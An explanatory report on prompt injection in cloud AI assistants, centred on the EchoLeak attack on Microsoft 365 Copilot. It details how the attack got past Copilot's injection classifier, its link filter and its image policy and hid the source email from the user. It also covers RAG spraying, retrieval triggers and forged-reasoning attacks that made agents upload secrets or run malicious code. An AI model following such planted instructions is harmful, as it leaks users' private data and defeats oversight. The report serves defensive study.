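# Untrusted Text and Sensitive Data in Cloud-Hosted AI Systems

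## What does a cloud AI assistant do with a company's data?

A cloud AI assistant is software that uses a company's mail, files and records to answer employees' questions and do small jobs for them. It runs on a provider's computers and relies on a large language model, a program that takes a passage of text and produces a likely continuation, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office suite, is one of the best documented. Salesforce, Slack and Notion sell assistants of the same general design.

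These assistants also read text that outsiders wrote. A mailbox holds a firm's contracts and salary letters alongside messages from suppliers, job applicants and strangers, and a search can return any of them. Language models act on instructions in ordinary language but cannot reliably identify who those instructions came from. An outsider who emails instructions to an employee therefore has some chance of steering the model while the firm's private data is in its input.

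### One question about a supplier

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks the assistant whether a certain supplier has raised its prices this year. She types the question on a company laptop, but nearly everything after that happens on machines her employer doesn't own.

The service first checks who she is. Her firm is a tenant, one of many customer organisations that share the cloud service. Microsoft creates the tenant automatically when a firm subscribes. The firm's administrators decide how strict the sign-in should be, such as whether staff need a second proof of identity besides a password, or a laptop that meets company rules, and the provider's software enforces those decisions.

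In the next step, called retrieval, a coordinating program that Microsoft calls the orchestrator searches the clerk's emails, chats and documents for passages relevant to her question. It returns only what she already has permission to view. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* argues against training a model on the firm's files instead, because training is expensive and the resulting model might not respect permissions. A model trained on the directors' salaries would lack the filter that lets a search leave them out when a clerk asks.

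The permission check covers who may read a document, not who wrote it. A search for the supplier's prices will probably turn up the contract, a few invoices, a chat between colleagues and the supplier's own emails. The firm controls the mailbox that holds those emails, and the provider controls the disks, but an outsider wrote them. Anyone else who knows the clerk's address can email her too. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw in Copilot that depended on this. Only employees could open the assistant, but any stranger could send an email that it would read.

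If the firm allows web search, the assistant also takes in text from web pages, which anyone may have written. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* explains the procedure for Copilot Chat, a version of the assistant that can't search company files by itself but uses the same orchestrator. The service derives a few search words from the question and sends them to Bing without the name of the user or the tenant. Bing is outside the Microsoft 365 service boundary and handles data under different terms. The search words can still hint at a firm's business. In Microsoft's example, an employee mentions a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam, and the service searches for Fabrikam's strategy and finances.

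The orchestrator then joins all this material into the context, which is all the text that the model receives for one answer. The context opens with a system prompt, standing instructions from the provider which, as Connell, in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, points out, the user never sees. A customer can add instructions of its own when it sets up an assistant for a particular department. For the clerk's question the context might have this makeup:

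| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Where it lay before the request |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The provider | The provider's machines |
| Department's instructions | The firm's administrators | The firm's tenant, on the provider's machines |
| The question | The clerk | Her laptop |
| Contract, invoices, chats | Mostly colleagues | The firm's tenant |
| The supplier's emails | An outsider | The clerk's mailbox, in the same tenant |
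| Web pages | Anyone | Public websites |

By the time the model receives it, all of this has become one long run of text.

The orchestrator sends the context to the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that one program uses to send requests to another. Encryption protects the text in transit. The model runs on expensive specialised chips that serve many customers, and the clerk's firm has little control over which chips process its requests. Microsoft routes requests to the nearest data centres in the region, or to other regions when demand is high, but keeps EU traffic within what it calls the EU Data Boundary.

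The assistant's provider may not own the computers that process the data. When Microsoft offered models from the AI company Anthropic in Copilot in September 2025, they ran outside Microsoft's environment. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) pointed out that Microsoft's commitments on data location and auditing therefore did not apply to them. By May 2026 the arrangement had changed, and *How M365 Copilot Works* (Sutheesh, 2026) described Anthropic's Claude as an optional sub-processor, which means that Anthropic handles the data on Microsoft's behalf. A firm that wants to know whose computers process its contracts therefore has to check periodically which model its staff have selected and what terms apply to it.

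The model returns more text. If the text is an answer, the orchestrator runs safety checks, stores a copy of the question and answer in the tenant for later audits, and passes the answer to the clerk's app for display. If the answer contains the address of an image, a browser displaying it will normally request the image from whatever machine has that address, unless a rule forbids it.

The model can also output a tool call, which is a line in an agreed format that tells other software to do something, such as search a database or email the supplier. A model that can call tools is an agent. The tool usually runs with the clerk's authority, on the provider's machines or a third party's. The model writes the call after reading the supplier's email, so the email can influence what the call says.

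### What a payroll website can rely on

The assistant handles data differently from an ordinary payroll website, where an employee picks a month and the site fetches her payslip from a database. The programmer wrote the database command in advance, with a gap for the month, and the database engine treats whatever fills the gap as a value to look up. Someone who types a database command into the month box gets an error or an empty page. Older sites that pasted the typed text straight into the command did execute such commands. This attack is called SQL injection, and programmers learned to prevent it by keeping instructions and data apart. The assistant's context has no such gap for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C wrote that current models enforce no security boundary between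 the instructions and the data in their context.

The payroll site also checks permissions. It uses the sign-in to identify the employee making the request, and it refuses to show her anyone else's payslip. This is enough because the person who signed in also wrote the request. With the assistant, the check can correctly approve the clerk, but the model may then use her permissions to follow instructions in the supplier's email.

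A firm sometimes has to send payroll data to the bank and the tax office. It can route all traffic from the payroll server through a firewall with an allowlist, which blocks requests to any destination not on the list. But an assistant's requests often start on the provider's machines, so the firm's firewall can't block them.

Payroll systems also keep one firm's data separate from another's. The server may be in the firm's basement. If it is in a cloud, the provider gives each customer separate accounts and databases, and often separate virtual machines. Copilot separates stored files in a comparable way. In Microsoft's example, an assistant in the tenant of one company, Contoso, can't see the data of another, Fabrikam. But the contexts of many companies pass through shared model-serving machines, where their separation depends on controls that only the provider can inspect.

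### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Joining trusted instructions to untrusted text makes possible a family of attacks called prompt injection. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls choosing the name in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, when other people were already discussing the flaw. His example is a translation app whose developer puts an instruction to translate into French before whatever the user types. A user who tells the app to ignore that instruction and write a pirate poem will quite likely get the poem. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user typing into the application, and in this example the damage is trivial.

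In indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in content that a model will read, such as an email, web page or record. The victim is usually the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built with GPT-4. An attacker could leave text on a web page for a search to find, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it. Text on a page steered Bing Chat's browser sidebar even when the text was invisible to human readers. David C gives an office example: a candidate hides a line in a CV, and the recruiter's scoring system treats the line as an order to approve the CV.

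Jailbreaking is different because it means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for instance by giving out a recipe for napalm. Willison (2024) wrote a post about the difference, and the clerk's assistant shows why it matters. An email that gets the assistant to forward a price list may not break any of the model's safety rules, since forwarding price lists is ordinary office work. A model that refused every request for napalm could still forward a price list to the wrong person.

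The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently, however. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues also used the term for attempts to get around content restrictions. A company buying "prompt injection protection" would benefit from asking the vendor which of these attacks it means.

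### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) gives a short test for when planted instructions can lead to data theft. An attacker may be able to steal data from any system that combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Security specialists call this theft exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it.

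Willison gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. A stranger writes to the mailbox and asks the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages to another address and then delete them. The mailbox contains the private data, the stranger's message is the untrusted content, and the forwarding function sends the data to the attacker. The attacker never logs in, and every component does roughly what its makers built it to do. An attempt may fail because models don't always respond the same way, but the attacker can try again with another email.

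Willison argues that removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft, even if the message completely fools the model. If the mailbox contains only published press releases, the assistant may follow the message's instructions, but it has nothing of value to forward. If the assistant handles only text from trustworthy colleagues, the stranger's request never reaches the model. If the assistant cannot send data out, the model may still collect the password resets, but they appear on the screen of the person who owns them.

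The clerk has less choice, because her question needs both the contract, which is private, and the supplier's emails, which are untrusted. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* describes a switch, Work IQ, that controls whether Copilot can refer to work data, but with it off the assistant can't search the mail and files that hold her answer. The remaining option is to block the route by which data could leave. Willison thinks this is generally the easiest of the three to remove, and vendors' fixes support his view. He lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking that route.

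OpenAI has since turned that repair into a product setting called Lockdown Mode, which began to reach ChatGPT users in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but it does not make the model harder to fool. OpenAI acknowledges, in a description Willison quotes, that planted instructions can still enter through a cached web page or an uploaded file and distort an answer.

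The way out for data isn't always obvious. Willison discusses a connector between AI agents and Supabase, a database service. An attacker could file a support ticket that led an agent to copy confidential records into the ticket, where the attacker could read them. The way out was the agent's permission to write to the database, which a read-only setting removes. An employee may also combine the three capabilities unintentionally by connecting one tool that reads her mail and another that fetches web pages, and neither tool's vendor can notice.

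The trifecta concerns data theft, so a system can pass the test and still do harm. An agent that can delete files or change a supplier's bank details can do so on an outsider's instructions without any private data leaving the firm. The attack may not even need a tool. Greshake and colleagues describe models that give users false summaries on an attacker's behalf, so a supplier's email might lead the assistant to report falsely that prices had stayed the same. A later guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, includes the ability to change things as well as the ability to communicate.

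## How could one email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files?

In June 2025 the company Aim Security published a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Its research group, Aim Labs, named the flaw EchoLeak. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, the researchers had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before they published. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

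There are no known victims. Microsoft told Goldman that it fixed the flaw before any customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). A theft could still have gone unnoticed, because the attack left very little for an employee to see.

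Suppose the purchasing clerk receives such an email. She doesn't have to open it for the attack to work. When she later asks Copilot something, perhaps how the firm handles parental leave, the search returns a piece of the email along with the genuine documents. The model follows the instructions in that piece and puts the most sensitive item in its context into the address of an image in its answer. To load the image, her browser sends the address, including the secret, to the attacker's server, which logs it.

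The researchers called this a zero-click attack because it needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the product, which here meant the clerk asking Copilot a question. Goldman's article describes Copilot scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's account, which is Aim Labs' own, the email takes effect only when Copilot retrieves it in response to a question. The attack could steal anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had fetched. As far as Aim Labs could tell, no setting available to the firm's administrators would have prevented it.

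### The controls that the email got past

Microsoft had anticipated such attacks, and one of its defences was an injection classifier, a separate model that tries to detect planted instructions before they reach the main one. Microsoft calls these instructions cross-prompt injection attacks, or XPIA. The researchers got past the classifier by wording the instructions as a request to the employee who received the email, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Employees often get emails asking them to look something up and pass it on, so planted instructions in this form closely resemble legitimate requests. Ravia adds that developers have few realistic examples to train a classifier on, while an attacker can choose any subject, tone or language. He thinks detection is difficult but possible. This was a single evasion, and measuring how often classifiers fail in general takes larger tests.

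Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, so that an employee couldn't click on an attacker's address. It writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to turn plain text into links, headings and images. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and because of an ordinary programming oversight, the filter detected only the common one. The researchers had the model use a less familiar form, and the link stayed in the answer. The attack now worked if the employee clicked the link.

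To avoid needing a click, they had the model include an image instead of a link, because browsers load images automatically. The filter missed the unusual notation for images too. But Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of domains the browser may load images from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

The list had about thirty entries, most of them Microsoft's own, and the researchers searched them for a server that would pass a request on. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found one in Teams that worked without this step and would fetch content from an address supplied in the request. The browser contacted Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker. Security specialists call this a server-side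 fetch, because the provider's computers request the web address instead of the user's browser. The browser's policy covers only the browser's own requests, so it did not block the one from Teams. A firewall at the clerk's firm probably wouldn't have blocked it either, since a firm that uses Teams has to let Teams traffic through.

The remaining control was the list of sources that Copilot usually shows with an answer, which could have led the clerk to an odd email from a stranger. But the attacker had included an instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and the model left it out. The list evidently depended on the model's own output, since one sentence from the attacker changed it.

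Microsoft could fix the link filter and the Teams service as it would any other software. The classifier and the source display are harder because both rely on a model to handle an attacker's wording correctly.

### How the search came to pick that email

The attack works only if the search selects the attacker's email from the thousands in a mailbox. Ravia explains the selection by assuming that Copilot searches by vectors, but he says that it might not. Microsoft keeps the details of its search engine private, although an older version of its *semantic index for copilot* listed the user's mailbox among the supported content.

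In a vector search, a program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train it so that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two vectors u and v align is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The system also turns the clerk's question into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to it, and adds those passages to the context.

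A short email has one vector, which will be close to the vectors of only a few questions. An attacker could study the firm and guess what its staff will ask, but Ravia says this gives a poor retrieval rate. Search systems usually split long documents into chunks, each with its own vector. Aim Labs therefore sent one long email with sections on everyday office subjects, such as starting a new job and taking leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. Each chunk could then match a different kind of question. Ravia calls this RAG spraying, after retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering questions from retrieved text.

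He also considered a subtler method. He reasoned that random changes to a passage's characters hardly affect a language model's ability to read it but can move its vector a long way. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". An attacker could use altered copies to cover many more questions, but would need to know which embedding model Copilot uses, and Aim Labs didn't. Ordinary headings were enough. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

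### Measuring retrieval

Most experiments on indirect prompt injection can't supply the missing rate because they skip the search. The experimenters put the malicious text straight into the context, or have a test user ask about the "latest email" and make sure it is the malicious one. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the search as well. They took eleven public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million passages, and chose 100 questions for each. For every question, they added one malicious text and checked whether it ranked among the top five results. Plain malicious instructions never reached the top five in any collection, because a paragraph telling a model to ignore other information has little in common with a question about medicine or tax.

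Chang and colleagues therefore divided the planted text into an attack fragment, which contains the instructions, and a trigger fragment, which exists only to get the text retrieved. If q is the question, E the embedding model and d the attack fragment, the attacker looks for a short trigger x that maximizes sim(E(q), E(x‖d)), where sim is cosine similarity and x‖d means x followed by d. The text enters the top five when this similarity exceeds that of the fifth-best genuine passage. An automated search can find a suitable trigger without access to the collection or the internals of the embedding model, for as little as $0.21 per question. In most collections, a trigger of about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) got the planted text retrieved almost every time. The two most resistant collections needed around fifteen tokens for retrieval rates that typically exceeded 80%.

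How closely the genuine passages matched the question affected whether the attack succeeded, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. An attacker would therefore find it easier to hijack a question on which the firm has few good documents.

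To test complete attacks, Chang and colleagues used the real mailbox of one employee at the energy company Enron. A language model generated ten likely questions from the mailbox, and the researchers planted one malicious email for each. An agent built on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini could search the mail, send messages, list contacts and run code. Another version divided the work among several agents. The table gives average success rates over five repetitions for an attack variant that combined the trigger with a copy of the expected question.

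| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the malicious instructions into an outgoing email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that steals login keys, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run code that steals login keys, several agents | 80% | 36% |

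The search returned the planted email at least 98% of the time in all these tests, so the differences arose after that step. GPT-4o almost never ran the malicious code when one agent did everything. When several agents shared the work, it ran the code in 80% of attempts (the figure in the paper's abstract). Chang and colleagues suspect that, because the agent running the code never saw the email, it treated the code as coming from a trusted teammate.

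The trigger seems less essential than the paper suggests. In its detailed results, an older method that copies the expected question into the malicious email also got that email into the top five every time for most of these goals. It did much worse only for the attack that spreads itself through outgoing mail, where the rate was 56% with GPT-4o. Both methods assume the attacker can predict the question reasonably well, though the exact wording mattered less because the agents often rephrased questions before searching.

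An attacker may also have to guess the embedding model. Triggers made with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, although triggers made with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues found ways around the defences they tried, such as rewording the user's question before the search and rejecting unnatural text. They didn't test Copilot or search systems that add keyword matching or re-rank their results, so the rates can't be applied to EchoLeak. They are still a good reason not to rely on a large mailbox to bury a malicious email.

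### "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened once the email was in the model's context. Ravia defines it as a case where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The stranger who sent the email had no right to see the firm's documents, but the email could refer to them, and the model supplied their contents.

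Ravia compares this with "suid" programs on Unix operating systems, which run with the rights of their owner, often the administrator, no matter who starts them. An ordinary user who can't read a protected file may be able to trick such a program into reading it. In this comparison, the email is the low-privilege program and the language model is the suid program it uses to reach privileged data. The comparison somewhat understates the model's risk, because a suid program normally performs a narrow job and its programmer can check each input against a fixed format, whereas an assistant has to accept requests in ordinary language.

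Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the component that contained it, which raises a score, and that it slightly affected the integrity of data. The database's analysts disagreed on both points.

"Buffer overflow" names a broad family of flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Ravia argues that giving one subfamily, stack overflows, its own name helped programmers develop a specific protection for it. He hopes the new term will do the same here, and he considers the main warning sign to be an outsider's email that refers to information beyond itself. Willison replied that the pattern was old and hardly needed a name, because models have never been able to take account of where text came from. The warning sign also appears in legitimate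 emails, such as one in which a supplier asks the clerk for last month's order numbers.

### What might have stopped it

In *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral (2025) propose defences for each stage of the attack. They worked from published material and ran no experiments. They suggest putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to follow commands inside them. They also propose provenance gating, where the assistant answers from internal sources unless the user explicitly asks for external ones. They would also restrict the format of answers, scan them for passwords and personal data, tighten the browser's list of allowed domains, and require a person's approval before the assistant contacts an outside address.

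Reddy and Gujral's table lists which of eight defences they expect to work against each step of the attack. They expect four to stop the zero-click theft itself: an allowlist for addresses, a stricter browser policy, a proxy that fetches only images with signed addresses, and human approval. The first three restrict where data can go, which is consistent with Willison's advice to block the ways data can leave. Reddy and Gujral expect tagging and provenance gating to fail at this step.

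The table is best read as informed opinion. Reddy and Gujral call it theoretical in its caption and, although they mention "our tests" in the accompanying text, say in their limitations section that there were none. Elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown senders are never used for questions about internal projects. That seems right, since the model would never receive the instructions, but it contradicts the mark in the table. Provenance gating would help the clerk less with her question about the supplier's prices, because she is asking for outside mail, which may include an attacker's email.

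A stricter browser policy also needs more care than its place in the table suggests. Copilot already had an allowlist, which included Teams as a Microsoft service. Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing only the company-owned domains that the application needs, without wildcards that admit many addresses at once. Someone would still have to check whether any allowed server forwards requests to third parties.

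### Was EchoLeak the first of its kind?

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. On the day of publication, Willison called it an "extended variant" of attacks he had seen in a dozen products. His list of earlier cases included a Microsoft Copilot flaw from August 2024. Hiding private data in the address of a link or image was already a known technique.

Ravia's detailed claim is narrower than the slogan. He writes that in earlier attacks, the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious resource, or the attacker could take only very restricted data. Field Effect, another security company, draws much the same distinction. It describes the technique as prompt injection, which researchers had demonstrated before, but considers EchoLeak unusual because it needed so little from the user and worked on a major business product. Ravia's narrower claim is plausible,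 though it is qualified with "as far as we know" and his company sells protection against such attacks.

Ravia also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's list. Reddy and Gujral go further, writing that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak and that it is the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection as a weapon against a product in use. But researchers had already made similar attacks work on commercial products, and the only people known to have used EchoLeak are those who discovered it. EchoLeak was new mostly because it combined an unsolicited email, an ordinary question and the failure of a series of defences. Its discoverers have since found three more zero-click chains in Copilot, together called ReLeak, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three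 Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported in December 2026.

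## Why does a model obey text it was only asked to read?

SQL injection, the attack on websites that paste typed text straight into a database command, exploits a similar weakness, and programmers found a dependable fix. Suppose the purchasing clerk's firm still has such a site for looking up suppliers' prices. She types a name, and the site puts it between quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the language that most business databases use:

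`SELECT price FROM offers WHERE supplier = 'Henderson'`

This works until she looks up O'Brien. The database engine treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it reads the supplier's name as "O" and the remaining letters as part of the command. Those letters aren't valid in a command, so she gets an error. An attacker would type something valid after the apostrophe, and the engine would run it.

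A parameterised query, the technical name for a command with a gap in it, prevents this by sending the command and the name separately:

`Command: SELECT price FROM offers WHERE supplier = ?`

`Value: O'Brien`

The engine interprets the command while the question mark still stands in for the name. When the name arrives, the engine can only compare it with the supplier names on file, whatever punctuation it contains. Websites adopted the fix slowly. David C puts the peak of SQL injection around 2010, more than a decade after the first descriptions, and says the attack is now rare on websites.

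*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the same flaw to early payphones. The phone network signalled the end of a call with a 2600 hertz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone, and callers used it to phone for free until the phone system moved its signals to a separate channel. Chen and colleagues think prompt injection also arises because commands and data share a channel, and that the remedy is again to separate them.

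### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens. The assistant's software may put the provider's instructions, the clerk's question and the supplier's email in separate fields, so that the request looks like a parameterised query, but the fields are joined before the model runs, with markers showing where each part begins and ends. Each marker names a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the clerk's question, "assistant" for the model's answers, and "tool" for whatever a search or another tool returns. Many recent models have a further role for reasoning, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

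*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains how these markers came about. Early language models only continued text, so a question might produce another question. People got answers by labelling the question as the user's and adding an assistant label after it, which the model would follow with a reply. Developers later replaced the labels with formal markers that their software inserts, and added roles as products needed them. They also came to rely on the roles for security, training models to give system text priority over user text and to use the information in tool text without following instructions in it.

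A database engine has code that treats values as data, but a language model has no equivalent code for text labeled "tool". The label is a few more tokens in the sequence, and the model learns from examples how much those tokens should affect its output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

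The calculation inside the model also mixes the sources. The model first turns each token into a vector, and in the usual design a word gets the same vector whether the provider or a stranger wrote it. It then updates the vector at each position, layer by layer, with information from other positions. This step is called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the attention sum by source:

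Σ(trusted positions j) αⱼvⱼ + Σ(untrusted positions j) αⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from position j, and αⱼ is the weight it receives. The model calculates the weights from the text. Training can teach it to give little weight to orders in an email, but nothing in the design forces those weights to be zero. If every weight on the email were zero, the assistant couldn't summarise it.

### Measuring which role a passage gets

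Ye and colleagues trained a probe to find out which role a model assigns to a passage, regardless of its marker. The probe is a simple classifier that estimates each token's role from the model's internal vectors. They trained it on ordinary web text rather than real conversations, because a user's message in a conversation both carries the user marker and sounds like a user. They put each passage inside each of the five markers in turn. Since the wording was the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only what the marker did to the vectors.

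They then tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the markers were correct, and 83% when there were no markers. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, the average was still 85%, and the probability that these passages were user text was only 2%. In this conversation, the style of the writing almost completely outweighed the markers.

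An assistant reading email faces a slightly different case, in which text that sounds like a user arrives marked as tool output. Ye and colleagues reproduced this by marking the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the probe still rated those messages 76% to 88% likely to be user text, depending on the model, and at most 20% likely to be tool output. Attackers don't need to imitate a style, because a plain statement that the next passage comes from the user also shifted the model's internal vectors towards the user role.

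A passage also registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the context, and adding more system markers made no difference. This may explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

The researchers also checked whether the confusion changes what agents do. They asked agents with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page, and hid a command in the page to upload the file. With the command alone, most models tried to upload the file in 0% to 2% of runs, although gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning, written in the style of the model's own notes and concluding that the upload was allowed, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

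The style of a forged argument seems to give it authority, even when the argument is absurd. The researchers varied the argument and the style separately in tests with harmful chat requests. Absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones, at 60% against 63%. Rewriting the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's typical phrasing cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

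To test ordinary injections, Ye and colleagues put the same command in 212 framings and sampled 1,000 attempts on an agent. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. Framings also differ in other ways, so some of this gap could come from how persuasive they are, but the relationship held after the researchers accounted for the role each framing claimed.

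If models take user-like text in a web page for the user's own words, they should have obeyed the plain command more often than they did. Ye and colleagues argue that models have memorised what common attacks look like. A model may refuse to upload a file of secrets because such requests are suspicious, without recognising that this one came from a web page. That would also explain why models with excellent scores on standard tests keep failing against people who adapt their attacks. The explanation is plausible, but Ye and colleagues infer the memorisation only from the models' behaviour.

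Later results from OpenAI fit this account without confirming it. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which appear to be much the same as the forged reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI used automated attackers in training. Ye and colleagues had expected developers to train this pattern away but argued that this would leave the underlying confusion in place. Running the probe on GPT-5.6 Sol could show whether they were right, but outsiders can't read that model's internal vectors. The probe results come from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

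### When an email should change what the assistant does

Even if developers fixed all this and a model could always identify who wrote each word, it would still have to decide what to do about a supplier's request.

This difficulty arises mainly in indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues introduced in 2023, because the victim has often asked the assistant to act on the same material that carries the attack. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One of the emails, supposedly from a vendor, contains hidden instructions to forward confidential messages. That email and a meeting request both come from outside and both ask for something, so a marker that records the source can't separate them. The difference is that the user asked Claude to reply to meeting requests, not to forward confidential mail.

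This distinction doesn't arise with a parameterised query, because a supplier's name should never change what a database command does. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* suggests letting untrusted content inform a language model but not change its goals, permissions or rules for using tools. This suits the clerk's original question well, because she needs the supplier's emails only as a source of prices.

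The line is harder to apply when she asks the assistant to deal with her inbox, because what needs doing then depends on the contents of the emails. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI advises users of its browser agent against telling it to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. Such a broad request makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. The advice is sensible, but following it means giving up some of the product's convenience.

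Even a narrow request can leave it unclear whether the assistant should do what an email asks. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to answer suppliers' questions about orders, and an email in a supplier's name arrives from a new address, asking for the list of outstanding orders. Sending the list is part of the task if the supplier has changed its address, but a leak if a fraudster wrote the email. The email could be identical in both cases, so the assistant would need information from elsewhere, such as confirmation from the supplier by phone, to tell them apart.

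OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares detecting such attacks to detecting lies, often without the necessary context. It describes an attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that used an email resembling a colleague's routine follow-up about staffing. The attack worked in half of the tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI regards such attacks as a form of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into handing over money or secrets.

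### Can anyone build the separation into a model?

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix like the parameterised query. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token from its context, so training it to prefer instructions over data, or highlighting the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with legitimate authority that an outsider may always be able to trick into misusing it. He advises reducing the damage with fixed limits outside the model, and not using a model where the remaining risk is intolerable. He fears a repeat of the decade of leaks that came before websites dealt with SQL injection.

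Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, also find the comparison with SQL injection misleading, mostly because it understates the consequences. An SQL attack usually reaches one database, while an attacker who plants a prompt can use any tool or permission the application has. Instructions can also arrive in images and sound recordings. The researchers worry that the comparison encourages people to think a sufficiently accurate classifier would solve the problem.

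The companies that sell the models don't claim a complete solution. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" but said it was aiming for agents that can do valuable work without significant risk from such attacks, a more modest goal than making them impossible. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP still considered it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

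Newer models have made some observers more hopeful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist and co-author of the *Promptware* paper, was more guarded. He wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that prevention is impossible in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected that the paper supporting the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart.

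Pant and colleagues try to prove the impossibility for models that process both kinds of text in the same way. Suppose someone has to guess from a model's internal vector whether a piece of text is trusted, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV)

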